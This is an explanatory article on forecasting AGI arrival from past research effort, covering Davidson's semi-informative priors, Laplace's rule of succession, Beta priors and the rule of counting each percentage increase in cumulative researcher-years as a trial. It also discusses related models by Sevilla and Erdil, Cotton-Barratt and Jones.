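# Cumulative researcher-years as a measure of AI progress, and models that give each percentage increase a constant chance of reaching AGI

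## Forecasting AGI from effort spent and failure so far

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical software that could do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Many forecasters try to date its arrival from the technology, by extrapolating test scores, estimating how much computation a human-level system would need, or surveying researchers. A smaller body of work instead derives a probability for each future year from the amount of research people have put into AI so far and the fact that none of it has yet produced AGI. This effort can be measured in calendar years or in researcher-years, where one researcher-year is a year of work by one researcher.

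The fullest treatment is *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), which Tom Davidson wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It uses a thought experiment. Suppose someone went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, which is usually treated as the start of AI as a field. Once a year they learn the inputs to AI research, such as researcher-years and computing power, and that nobody has built AGI yet. What probability should they give, in 2021, to AGI being built by some later year?

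Davidson defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. A collection of narrow programs qualifies if together they can do these tasks.

The isolated forecaster may use common sense and general history, including the record of other scientific fields that set out to build something ambitious. The forecaster may not use anything about the methods or achievements of AI, expert surveys, or estimates of how close the field is to AGI. Davidson excludes even the modest claim that AGI will not arrive in the next couple of years because current systems are still some way off. He thinks such evidence has some value, but he wants a prior, meaning the probability that someone holds before seeing a given body of evidence and can then update in light of it. The more confidence a reader has in arguments from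 the technology itself, the less weight the prior deserves.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace studied a similar problem. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the N days so far. Estimating the probability from the share of past mornings with a sunrise gives 100%, but three sunrises hardly justify certainty about a fourth. This method works even worse for AGI because it gives a probability of zero to any technology that nobody has built before, as Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to Davidson's work, points out.

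Laplace treated each day as a trial with a constant but unknown chance p of success (a sunrise). Since he did not know p, he spread his belief evenly over every value from 0 to 1. Each observation then shifts weight, by Bayes' rule, toward the values of p that made it more likely. After N sunrises in a row, the average value of p is (N + 1)/(N + 2), so three sunrises give 4/5. The formula equals the share of successes after adding two "virtual" observations, one success and one failure, before the first real one.

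For AI, let a trial be a calendar year and let success be AGI. After n failures the rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) for the next year. From 1956 to the end of 2020 there were 64 failures, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66, or about 1.5%. To look further ahead, multiply the chances of continued failure. For the sixteen years to the end of 2036 they are

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80,

which leaves 20% for AGI by 2036. (Davidson prints the last factor as 81/82, which is one year too many, but the rounded answer is the same.) He chose 2036 because Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, had written in 2016 that he saw a better than 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years.

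In this model, the true hazard, p, is constant. It is the chance that AGI arrives in the next trial, given that it has not arrived yet. The forecaster's estimate of the hazard, written E(p) for the expected value of p, falls with every failure, because each failure is evidence against high values of p. A run of 64 annual failures would have a probability of about 1 in 850 if p were 10%, and more than 1 in 2 if p were 1%. After 64 years of failure, the forecaster therefore believes p is probably small, although AGI has not become any harder to build.

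### Two faults in the calculation

Davidson finds the 20% far too high because Laplace's rule starts with too high a chance of success. Applied at Dartmouth, before any failures, the rule would have put the chance of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% (1 − 1/11) within ten years. These figures are implausible even to someone who knows nothing about AI, since ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

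Laplace's rule starts out too optimistic about AGI, and 64 years of failure have not removed the effect of that optimism on its forecasts. Under the rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will come next year is the run of failures, whereas a sensible forecaster in 1956 already had a reason for doubt before the first failure. Including that reason also lowers the probability of AGI by 2036, by a factor of almost five on Davidson's preferred inputs.

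The other fault is that the answer depends on the length of a trial, and nothing makes a year the natural choice. With two-year trials, the first decade contains five trials, and Laplace's rule gives an 83% chance of AGI within that decade. With one-month trials, the decade contains 120, and the rule gives 99%. Spreading belief evenly over the chance per month is much more optimistic than spreading it evenly over the chance per year.

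This second fault affects the forecast for 2036 less than the early figures suggest. With monthly trials there are 768 failures up to 2020 and 192 more trials by 2036, and the rule again gives 20%. By 2020 the real observations far outnumber the two virtual ones, however short the trials are. The choice of unit matters mostly when the record is short, but its effect there is a sign that the even spread was never a neutral description of ignorance.

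### A prior with some information in it

Davidson's repair keeps the trials and replaces the even spread. He draws the prior over p from the Beta family, a set of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. They behave like Laplace's virtual observations: α is the number of virtual successes and β the number of virtual failures. The average of p is α/(α + β), and each real failure adds one to the count of failures. After n failures, then,

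E(p) = α/(α + β + n).

At n = 0 this is the chance of success on the very first trial, the first-trial probability. Write it as 1/γ, so that γ = (α + β)/α, and the update rule becomes

E(p) = 1/(γ + n/α).

The two terms in the denominator hold two separate reasons for doubt. γ expresses how hard AGI looked before anyone had tried, and n/α expresses what the failures have added since. Laplace's rule is the case γ = 2 and α = 1. (Several statisticians and philosophers had already proposed Beta priors as a generalisation of Laplace's rule, and with α = 1 the scheme coincides with one that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used in his work on inductive logic.)

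The number of virtual successes, α, determines how quickly failures lower the estimated chance of AGI per trial. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, a hundred failures lower the estimate to 1/200 with α = 1, to 1/110 with α = 10, and to 1/1,100 with α = 0.1. Davidson considers the last two updates unreasonable. He argues that a century of failure should moderately surprise someone who expected a 1% chance each year, so it should lower the estimate noticeably, but not elevenfold. He favours values between 0.5 and 1 and mostly uses 1. He presents these as judgments about which updates look sensible. The choice within that range has little effect on the forecast. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, moving α from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

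Setting α = 1 also makes the arithmetic very short. β is then γ − 1, and the chance of failing the next trial after n failures is (β + n)/(β + n + 1). Multiply m such fractions in a row and everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. What remains is the chance of m further failures, (β + n)/(β + n + m), and so

chance of success in the next m trials = m/(β + n + m).

In Laplace's case β = 1, so with n = 64 and m = 16 the probability is 16/81, the same 20% as before. Davidson's central value for the first-trial probability is 1/300, which he bases on loose comparisons with other ambitious research efforts. That makes β 299 and lowers the result to 16/379, or 4.2%. When n = 0 and m = β, the formula gives one half, so β is the number of trials within which a forecaster would have given success a 50% chance before any trials had taken place.

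The table applies the formula to a few first-trial probabilities, treating each calendar year as a trial and counting failures from a 1956 start date.

| First-trial probability | β | AGI within the first 10 years | AGI within the first 100 years | AGI by 2036, given none by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 | 91% | 99% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 49 | 17% | 67% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 9% | 50% | 8.9% |
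| 1/300 | 299 | 3% | 25% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 1% | 9% | 1.5% |

If α is 1, trials are calendar years and the count starts in 1956, the 2036 figure in the last column cannot exceed 16/80, or 20%, whatever the first-trial probability, because β cannot be negative. Laplace's answer is therefore close to the highest this version of the model can give.

Past failure lowers the estimated chance of AGI only slightly if that chance started low. Under Laplace's rule, 64 years without AGI cut the estimated annual chance from 1/2 to 1/66. Starting from 1/300, they cut it only to 1/364, a fall of less than a fifth, because 64 years of failure would not surprise someone who expected to wait about three centuries. Davidson concludes that the absence of AGI so far is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. Within this framework, a forecast much below 5% has to come mainly from a belief, held before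 the research began, that the task would take hundreds or thousands of years.

The repair also keeps the choice of unit from affecting the forecast, provided the first-trial probability comes from a judgment about a stretch of real time. Suppose the forecaster thinks the first twenty years of work had a 10% chance of success. With yearly trials, β is then 180, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/260, or 6.2%. With monthly trials, β, n and m are all twelve times larger, so the ratio is the same.

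A first-trial probability is easy to confuse with the forecast it produces. Epoch AI gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, but that is roughly his result for the chance of AGI by 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would raise that chance to 15%.

### Earlier and alternative versions

Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen applied this kind of reasoning to AGI before Davidson, in a 2013 working paper on what one can predict about AGI when one knows very little. Laplace's rule was among their arguments. According to *New Paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, they tried to predict when it would become clear how much further progress AGI requires, rather than when AGI itself would arrive. They argued for modeling this wait with a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail that gives very long waits a fair share of the probability.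 They concluded that such a distribution calls for more emphasis on short-term strategies than a less skewed one with the same median.

Davidson also cites an unpublished article on Laplace's rule by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which Ord puts growth in the number of researchers between 3% and 12% a year.

A later proposal, Sevilla and Erdil's *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* (2022), directly addresses the problem of choosing a unit. Its example is a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. One seismologist counts the decade as a single trial and finds a chance of 2/3 that the next decade will be quiet too. Her assistant counts ten yearly trials and finds 11/21, or 52%. They disagree because they started from different priors without noticing. Before any data came in, her prior gave a quiet decade a chance of 1/2, while his gave it 1/11.

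Sevilla and Erdil therefore drop discrete trials and let time run continuously. When there has been no success for a time T, one of their two routes to an answer is to cut that time into ever more and ever shorter trials and see where Laplace's rule settles. The chance of no success during a further time t turns out to be

1/(1 + t/T).

With T = 64 and t = 16 this is 0.8, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is again 20%. The results agree because the rule is the formula m/(β + n + m) with β set to zero. It is also the simplest form of the Pareto distribution.

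The rule removes the dependence on units but not the optimism, as Sevilla and Erdil warn. They expect it to do badly when there is good reason to think success will take long and the record is still short, and they recommend a more informative prior for such cases. Davidson points out that on a Pareto curve, the chance of success in the next year after one year of failure equals the chance of success in the next thirty years after thirty years of failure. This seems fair when the record is already long, but for a field one year old it repeats Laplace's mistake, because the failure so far is again the only reason for doubt. Davidson's repair therefore looks better for AGI, though it requires someone to choose a first-trial probability.

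### What a calendar year leaves out

The forecast also depends on the choice of start date, though only slightly within the modern period if the first-trial probability is 1/300. Counting from 2000 instead of 1956 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%, and counting from 1945, the date Davidson gives for the first digital computer, lowers it to 4.1%. But someone could argue that the count should begin in 5000 BC, because people have tried to automate their work for as long as there have been societies. The thousands of additional failures would then lower the chance to 0.22%.

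Davidson replies that a year in the ancient world, when technology changed far more slowly, should not count as a full trial. He tries weighting years by world population, economic growth, or technological progress in a leading country, for which he uses French income per head. In each case he sets the average year between 1956 and 2020 equal to one trial. The nearly seven thousand years before 1956 then count as between 139 and 220 trials, and the forecast for 2036 rises back to about 3%.

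That reply also applies to recent decades. If a year under the pharaohs counts for less because fewer people were inventing things, then 1957 should perhaps count for less than 2019. In his rough estimates of growth, Davidson supposes there were ten AI researchers in 1956. For recent years he cites one count of 22,400 researchers who published in 2019, and a study by the Chinese technology company Tencent that put the worldwide number at 200,000 in 2017. These figures clearly rest on different definitions, but by any of them the field has grown more than a thousandfold since 1956. Counting calendar years nevertheless treats each year as one trial, regardless of how many people worked on AI.

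## The case for counting percentage increases in research

To account for the field's size, Davidson treats each 1% increase in cumulative researcher-years as a trial, instead of each calendar year. Cumulative researcher-years, written R, are all the researcher-years spent on AI up to a given date. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 1,010 is one trial, and so is going from 1,000,000 to 1,010,000, although the second increase takes a thousand times as much work. Davidson assumes that every such increase has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, an assumption called the percentage rule below.

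The 1% figure is just a convenient step size. Davidson's calculations use a continuous version, which he gives in notes to the Open Philanthropy edition of his report. In this version, the chance of AGI while the total grows from R₁ to R₂ depends only on the ratio R₂/R₁, and for small increases it is proportional to ln(R₂/R₁). A doubling contains about 70 steps of 1%, so every doubling has the same true chance of success wherever it begins.

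A researcher-year in 2019 was presumably as much work as one in 1960, so counting percentage increases is not an obvious choice. Davidson's case for it rests on two claims that need different kinds of support. The first is that R can stand in for the level of AI technology, A, because a given percentage rise in R always produces the same percentage rise in A. The second is that each 1% rise in A has a constant chance of producing AGI.

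### From researcher-years to a level of technology

The claim that R can stand in for A comes from a model of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·L·A^φ

In Jones's setting, A is the technology of a whole economy. Davidson applies the equation to AI, where nobody observes A directly. The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a positive constant that sets how much each contributes. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing technology affects further research. If φ is above 0, past progress makes researchers more productive, for instance by giving them better tools. If φ is below 0, past progress makes them less productive, perhaps because they found the easy ideas first.

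To get from researchers to researcher-years, divide both sides by A^φ and add up over all time so far. On the right, adding up L over time gives R, so the total is δR. On the left, the integral is A^(1−φ)/(1−φ), provided that φ is below 1 and that A was zero when R was zero. Rearranging gives

A = k·R^m, where m = 1/(1 − φ) and k = [(1 − φ)δ]^m.

If R rises by 1%, A grows by a factor of 1.01^m, and this factor is the same however large R already is.

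| φ | m | Rise in A from 1% more R |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.50% |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.01% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10.5% |

L no longer appears in the result, so only the total number of researcher-years matters. A thousand people working for one year add as much as ten people working for a century. Davidson acknowledges that this leaves out any benefit from spreading research over a longer time.

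The condition that φ is below 1 comes from the growth rate of A, which is δ·L·A^(φ−1). If φ were 1, the growth rate would be δL, so doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of technological growth. Jones argued against this because the research workforce grew exponentially in the twentieth century while the growth rate of technology stayed roughly constant. With φ below 1, a workforce that grows steadily at a rate g eventually produces steady growth in A at the rate m·g, which fits the twentieth-century record. Estimates of research productivity are needed to tell whether AI research follows the same pattern. With φ above 1, A would become infinite after a finite amount of research.

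Davidson also tried two other ways of turning researchers into trials. The first counts each researcher-year as one trial, which ignores diminishing returns. The second makes the number of trials in a year proportional to the logarithm of the number of people working that year, which allows for diminishing returns within a year but not from one year to the next. He thinks this logarithmic count gives plausible-looking forecasts, but it has no simple connection to Jones's model, so he prefers to count percentage increases in R.

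### Why the chance might follow percentages of A

The growth model, A = k·R^m, does not include AGI. Someone could accept it and still believe that AGI will arrive once A passes some known level, in which case no earlier step would have any chance of success. Someone could also accept that each 1% increase in A has a constant chance of reaching AGI, but think that computing power, rather than research, determines A.

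Davidson says that assuming a constant chance of AGI per 1% increase in A is not trivial, and he names a simple alternative, in which equal absolute increases in A have equal chances. For example, suppose φ is 0.5, so that A rises with the square of R, and start from A = 1. One doubling of R takes A to 4, and the next takes it to 16. The percentage assumption gives both doublings the same chance of AGI because each multiplies A by four. Under the alternative, the second doubling is four times as likely to produce AGI as the first, as long as the chances are small, because A rises by 12 rather than 3.

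One reason to count percentage increases is that each 1% of progress seems to involve a similar amount of qualitative change. Davidson's impression is that impressive breakthroughs do not become more frequent per 1% as technology advances. He points out that the scientific workforce has grown exponentially in many areas since about 1950, yet neither productivity growth nor the rate of life-changing discoveries has visibly accelerated. He concedes that the point about discoveries is more debatable. If productivity grows by a steady percentage each year and discoveries arrive at a steady rate, each 1% of progress brings a similar number of discoveries.

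This is fairly weak support, because it concerns technology in general and the forecast concerns a single invention. A steady overall rate of discovery does not show that any particular discovery was equally likely at each stage. For AI, there is also no agreed scale for A against which to count breakthroughs.

Davidson's other reason seems stronger. His uncertainty about how much research AGI requires covers several orders of magnitude. Someone in 1956 could hardly have known whether the task would take ten thousand researcher-years or a hundred million. But if each researcher-year had the same unknown chance of success, the forecast would imply that they did know, at least roughly. With one virtual success, the chance of AGI within the first R researcher-years is R/(β + R), which reaches 25% at a third of β, 50% at β and 75% at three times β. Half the probability therefore lies within a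 ninefold range of effort. A total growing at 11% a year, Davidson's central figure for AI, crosses that range in 21 years.

Davidson similarly says that if equal absolute amounts of research effort have equal chances of producing AGI, almost all the probability falls within one or two orders of magnitude of effort. While effort grows exponentially, the field covers that range in about twenty years, and he does not think anyone has grounds for singling out such a period. Giving each percentage increase the same chance avoids this problem because the field has to multiply its total effort repeatedly to accumulate many trials.

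Counting percentage increases may give too much probability to very long waits, however. In one of Davidson's calculations, the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant, and the percentage rule gives a 41% chance that AGI takes more than 1.2 million years. With 12.9% growth before 2100, the chance is still 28%. Davidson welcomes these long tails because some readers worry that his calendar-year version gives very long waits too little probability. But being unsure whether AGI needs ten thousand researcher-years or a hundred million does not require giving so much probability to waits of over a million years, so a reader could accept the argument from uncertainty and still want a distribution that ends sooner.

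The argument from uncertainty is about the forecaster's beliefs. Davidson defends the framework by asking whether it spreads probability reasonably over total effort, and he does not think that AI research is literally a series of independent trials. Judged by that spread, the percentage rule does not strictly need A.

### Logarithmic returns without a growth model

In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) reached a similar rule without a model of technological growth. The article is part of a series on how to prioritize research problems, which Cotton-Barratt began by asking how hard it is to build an economically efficient fusion reactor, settle the Goldbach conjecture or produce a machine superintelligence. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* contrasts such problems with giving every child a laptop, which is hard but has a cost people could estimate fairly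 well.

Let D be the effort that a problem requires, and suppose a forecaster knows only that D lies somewhere between a lower limit and an upper limit that are many orders of magnitude apart. One natural way to express this ignorance is to give every doubling within the range the same probability. The chance that an effort of R is enough is then

ln(R/D_min) / ln(D_max/D_min),

which rises in a straight line with the logarithm of R. An extra 1% of effort adds the same probability anywhere in the range, while one extra researcher-year adds less and less. Cotton-Barratt states the result as a rule for expected benefits, which should often be proportional to log(R) plus a constant.

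He then extends the rule from single problems to whole areas of work, such as a research field made up of many one-off problems. If the difficulties of these problems are spread evenly over a logarithmic scale, people will solve about the same number of them with each doubling of total effort. He supports this with data on drug approvals, industrial experience curves, quality of life and the history of research. These data are only indirect evidence about AGI. If researchers in a field solve equal numbers of problems with each doubling, a problem picked at random from that field is about equally likely to be solved during any given doubling, and a forecaster who cannot distinguish AGI from other problems could treat it the same way. But AGI may be far from typical, since it is probably harder than most problems solved in any field.

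Cotton-Barratt's approach also has limits that the growth model does not show. A Global Priorities Project post from the series points out that the probability cannot stay level over an endless range, because it would not add up to 1. The post also describes a task that combines a part of radically unknown difficulty with repetitive work that is certain to take 1,000 units of effort. The task cannot succeed before 1,000 units, and much of the probability may lie just above that point, so returns there are not even approximately logarithmic, though they may become so at higher levels of effort. If AGI needs a large amount of routine engineering whatever the underlying ideas turn out to be, the percentage rule overestimates the chance of early success.

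Cotton-Barratt's rule and Davidson's start from similar beliefs, but failure raises the chance that the next tenfold increase in effort succeeds under the first rule and lowers it under the second. Suppose the required effort lies within a range of six orders of magnitude. Cotton-Barratt's rule spreads the probability evenly across those orders of magnitude, so the first tenfold increase has a 1/6 chance of success. If three tenfold increases fail, only three remain, and the next has a 1/3 chance. Davidson's percentage rule, with one virtual success and the same 1/6 chance for the first tenfold increase, gives the next a 1/9 chance after three failures. The results differ because failure suggests that success is near only when there is a trusted upper limit on the required effort, and is otherwise evidence that the problem is hard.

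Davidson recommends the even logarithmic spread to anyone who has such an upper limit. His own framework works poorly with one. He gives the example of a forecaster who is 90% confident that AGI will come within twenty tenfold increases in computing power. To match this forecast with one virtual success, the framework has to put more than half of the probability on the first three increases. For researcher-years, it is hard to see where a trustworthy upper limit would come from, so his choice of framework seems reasonable here.

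Research can also fail for reasons other than the difficulty of the problem. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) models an agent who brainstorms approaches to a problem without knowing how hard it is, and who cannot be sure whether a failure reflects a bad idea or a hard problem. The percentage rule does not distinguish between the two, so a decade spent on a dead end lowers the estimate as much as a decade of well-aimed work if R grew by the same percentage in both.

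The argument may also be circular. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers someone who can tell somewhat reliably which lines of inquiry are promising. If the promise of these lines ranges over many orders of magnitude, total progress approaches a ceiling. This is worse than logarithmic growth but looks similar over a wide range of effort. The essay concedes that this model largely "assumes the conclusion", because diminishing returns follow almost directly from the assumed range of promise. The same criticism applies to assuming an even spread over the logarithm of difficulty.

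A more independent reason to expect logarithmic returns comes from modelling research as a search through a tree of options. If each level has ten times as many options as the level above, searching one level deeper takes about ten times the effort. If each level also adds a similar benefit, total benefit rises with the logarithm of effort. But the argument depends on how well researchers can discard bad options in advance, and it gives no particular reason to think that AGI is equally likely to be found at each level.

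### What the field knew at the start

The derivation of A = k·R^m assumed that AI technology was at zero when research began. Under that assumption, going from zero researcher-years to one would be an infinite percentage increase, so the percentage rule would imply infinitely many trials. Epoch AI notes that the rule avoids this problem because the field started above a zero level of technology. But with a starting level above zero, percentage increases in R no longer correspond exactly to percentage increases in A.

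Call the starting level A₀ and count R from that moment. Integrating Jones's equation now gives

A^(1−φ) = A₀^(1−φ) + (1 − φ)δR.

Take φ = 0.5 and A₀ = 1, and write x for δR/2, so that A = (1 + x)². A 1% increase in R then raises A by about 0.18% when x is 0.1, 1.0% when x is 1, and about 1.8% when x is 10. The figure approaches the simple formula's 2.01% only when research since the start is much larger than the initial stock of knowledge. A forecaster who applied the percentage rule from the first day would therefore count far too many failures in the early years.

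Converting the starting knowledge into an equivalent amount of research solves this problem. Let R₀ be the number of researcher-years that would have produced A₀ from nothing. Then A = k·(R₀ + R)^m holds exactly, and the percentage rule works if the total includes R₀. Davidson does something similar. He assumes that AI technology was already growing at a steady rate by 1956, which implies that a small number of researcher-years came before the start date.

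How small that number is depends on the growth rate. If there were ten researchers in 1956 and their number had always grown by 11% a year, they and their predecessors had done about 96 researcher-years of work by then. That looks low, since early AI researchers could draw on mathematical logic, statistics and the digital computer. If this earlier work was instead worth 10,000 researcher-years, the total including it would have grown about ninefold between 1956 and 2020, rather than about 800-fold. Between 2020 and 2036 it would grow by a factor of 4.8 rather than 5.3, if 11% growth continued. Counting more earlier work thus removes many past failures but very few future trials, so it raises the forecast somewhat, as a later start date would.

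The correction also depends on φ. With A₀ = 1, R₀ is 1/((1 − φ)δ), which is 2/δ when φ is 0.5, 10/δ when it is 0.9 and 100/δ when it is 0.99. If φ is only slightly below 1, research since the start may take a very long time to exceed the initial stock. Until then, each researcher-year, rather than each 1% of R, raises A by a nearly constant percentage. A value of φ close to 1 would therefore give almost the same result as φ = 1 while the field is young, so one of Davidson's objections to equal chances per researcher-year, that φ would have to be exactly 1, is too strict.

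### Researchers working in parallel

Jones's equation, as Davidson uses it, also simplifies by assuming that twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a given year. In practice, researchers may duplicate one another's work or wait for the same results. Economists often allow for this by replacing L with L^v, where v is between 0 and 1. With v = 0.5, a field needs four times as many researchers to progress twice as fast.

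Davidson remarks that this would not change any of his results. He is interested only in how fast AI advances relative to a typical field of research, and v slows both in the same way. He is right if the number of researchers has always grown exponentially at a constant rate, because the accumulated total of L^v is then proportional to R^v. A 1% increase in R still raises A by a fixed percentage, but the exponent is v·m instead of m.

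The remark does not hold while the growth rate is changing. Suppose v is 0.5 and growth in the number of researchers jumps from 5% to 20% a year, compounded continuously. R's growth rate rises gradually, because the new researchers' work adds to a large stock of past work, and it reaches 14.2% a year ten years after the jump. With v = 0.5, A's rate of progress takes exactly twice as long to adjust, and after ten years A is advancing only as fast as it would if R had been growing steadily at 9.5%. Over the decade, the percentage rule gives about a third more progress than the model with crowding. When growth slows, the percentage rule gives too little progress instead.

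So crowding matters most after a sudden rush of people into the field, when the percentage rule overstates how productive the rush is. In the example, the error reached a third only with a fourfold jump in the growth rate and fairly severe crowding.

### Why the forecast does not depend on φ

Davidson doesn't need to estimate φ, even though it determines whether 1% more research raises A by half a percent or by ten. The chance of AGI per 1% increase in R is roughly m times the chance per 1% increase in A, and he sets the chance for R directly, by comparing AI with a typical field of research. Suppose that chance is 0.2%. It could come from φ = 0 and a 0.2% chance per 1% increase in A, or from φ = 0.5 and a 0.1% chance per 1% increase in A. Both give the same forecast for every future year.

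Nobody measures A, the level of AI technology, so its scale is a matter of choice, and the value of φ depends on that choice. If φ is 0.5 for one measure of AI technology, it is 0 for the square root of that measure, which describes the same progress equally well. Equal percentage steps in A are still equal percentage steps in its square root, since a 1% rise in A is always about a 0.5% rise in the square root. But on a logarithmic scale, equal percentage steps in A become equal absolute steps. The assumption of a constant chance of AGI per 1% rise in A is therefore a substantive claim, even though the value of φ for an unmeasured A is not.

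The forecast does need φ and δ to stay constant. Suppose φ is 0.5 for the field's first decades and then drops to 0, with δ changing at the same moment so that research productivity does not jump. At first, a 1% increase in R still raises A by about 2%. Once R has doubled, the same increase raises A by only 1.3%, and after a tenfold rise in R, by about 1.05%. A forecaster who had correctly set the chance of AGI per 1% increase in R before the change would by then be overstating it by a factor of almost two. In the data that the model uses, the only sign of this error would be that AGI had not arrived.

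## What a constant chance per percent implies for dates

To turn the percentage rule into dates, a forecaster needs to know the chance of AGI per percentage increase in cumulative researcher-years and how fast that total will grow. It is easier to see how growth affects the forecast if we first treat the chance as known and account for past failures later.

### If the chance were known

Let λ be the chance of AGI per unit increase in ln R, so that a small rise dR in the total has a chance of λ·dR/R. While the total grows from R₀ to R, these small chances add up to λ·ln(R/R₀). The probability of getting through all of them without AGI is e raised to minus that sum, which equals

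(R/R₀)^(−λ).

This is a Pareto curve again, but over research effort instead of time.

Suppose every doubling of R has a 5% chance of producing AGI. Then λ is 0.074, because 2^(−0.074) is 0.95. The cumulative chance of AGI reaches 50% after 13.5 doublings, when R has grown about 11,700-fold. At 11% growth a year, a doubling takes 6.6 years, so the median date is about 90 years away. At 4.3% growth, it is about 220 years away.

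Exponential growth multiplies R by the same factor every year, so the yearly hazard is constant. In this example it is 0.77% at 11% growth and 0.31% at 4.3%.

When the number of researchers is fixed, the total rises by the same amount each year, which is an ever smaller percentage, so the hazard falls. If the workforce has been the same size from the start, R is proportional to the field's age t, and the hazard is λ/t. With the same λ, the hazard is 0.74% a year when the field is ten years old and 0.074% when it is a hundred.

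If a field that has always grown by 11% a year stops growing, its past work equals about 9.6 years of work at its current size. Over the next 90 years, R grows only about tenfold, so the chance of AGI by then is 16% instead of 50%, and the median time to AGI rises to roughly 112,000 years.

The median of 90 years is therefore as much a claim about how many researchers will be hired as about when AGI will arrive. If researcher numbers also grew 11,700-fold, the 200,000 people in Tencent's count for 2017 would become 2.3 billion, and the much narrower count of 22,400 published researchers would become about 260 million.

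Someone who knew λ would also learn nothing from failure. Davidson's framework approaches this case as the number of virtual successes goes to infinity. He rejects it for AGI because the forecaster would be just as hopeful after 10,000 years of failed effort as at the start. So the forecaster has to treat the chance as uncertain and start with some estimate of it.

### Where the figure of 1/300 comes from

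Davidson first estimates a chance per calendar year. He looks for reference classes, meaning groups of cases that resemble AGI in some relevant way, and uses each to estimate a first-trial probability.

The class he finds most informative is ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious field of science or engineering is explicitly trying to develop. He lists 11 past successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he does not calculate the chance of success directly from it. His optimistic estimate is a 50% chance within 50 years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/50. His conservative estimate, which tries to adjust for the missing failures, is 25% within a century, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. He also argues that the chance within a century should be above 3%, which puts the first-trial probability above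 1/3,000.

Two other classes mainly set upper limits on the first-trial probability. The first assumes that researchers in 2020 were pursuing ten transformative technologies. If each had a high first-trial probability, several should arrive soon. Davidson puts the expected number arriving within ten years below 0.5, which gives an upper limit of 1/100. An expected number below 0.25 would lower the limit to 1/300. For the second class, he assumes that technology has transformed work and society twice, and that the chance of this happening in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress. AGI in particular must be less likely than a transformative technology of some kind, so this gives an upper limit of 1/130.

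The last class, notable mathematical conjectures, has the best data, but he considers it the least relevant. The research group AI Impacts studied how long these conjectures stay open and found that an unsolved one has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year of research.

Davidson favours the range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 and settles on about 1/300, "perhaps higher", without using a formula to combine the preceding numbers. He chooses so low a value partly because AGI seems to need many separate achievements. He considers all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reader could reasonably choose numbers three or more times higher or lower than his. A factor of three either way from 1/300 already covers nearly his whole preferred range.

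A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's guide rejects this whole step, arguing that no event clearly counts as the first trial and that such a trial has no sensible probability. This objection is fair if the forecaster has to picture AGI arriving in 1957. It is weaker if the forecaster instead judges the chance of success within 50 or 100 years of work, and with one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to a 25% chance within a century.

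Anyone making these judgments in 2021 already knew that decades of AI research had not produced AGI. If that knowledge made 1/300 seem more reasonable than 1/100, the model counts the same failures twice, and the probability it gives for AGI is too low.

### From calendar years to researcher-years

To convert a chance per calendar year into a chance per percentage increase in R, Davidson asks how fast research effort grows in a typical field. If research effort in AI had grown at that rate, he thinks the calendar-year forecast should stay the same. If it has grown faster, each calendar year should count as more than one trial.

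For typical growth he uses 4.3% a year, a figure from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. It is the average growth in the effective number of researchers in the United States from 1930 to 2014, and AI research would have grown at this rate if it had kept a constant share of American research. When the number of researchers grows steadily, R grows at the same rate, so a typical year raises R by 4.3%. Each such increase starts with a 1/300 chance of producing AGI.

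Davidson's central figure for AI is 11% a year, which he bases on the growth in peer-reviewed papers. The number of 4.3% steps in a year is then

ln 1.11 / ln 1.043 = 2.48.

The 64 years to the end of 2020 contain 158.6 steps, all of them failures, and the next 16 years contain 39.7. With β = 299, the formula from the calendar-year model gives

39.7/(299 + 158.6 + 39.7) ≈ 8.0%

for AGI by 2036. Davidson's own table has 7.9%. Calendar years gave 4.2%.

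Faster growth multiplies the number of future trials by 2.48, but the forecast less than doubles, because the number of past failures grows by the same factor. If the chance were known to be 1/300 per step, past failures would not affect the forecast, which would be 12.4%. If R had grown by 4.3% a year until 2020 and by 11% afterwards, the forecast would be 9.9%. If growth is constant from 1956 to 2036, there are four past trials for each future one, so no growth rate can raise the forecast above the 20% that Laplace's rule gives.

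The known and unknown chances fit into one formula. With one virtual success, the Beta prior is very close to an exponential distribution over λ. Averaging (R/R₀)^(−λ) over that distribution gives the probability of no AGI as

12.6/(12.6 + ln(R/R₀)),

where R₀ is the total in 1956 and 12.6 is 299 × ln 1.043. The first doubling after 1956 has a chance of about 5.2%, close to the 5% in the earlier example. (Davidson gives roughly 6%.) After the failures up to 2020, the next doubling has a chance of 3.5%.

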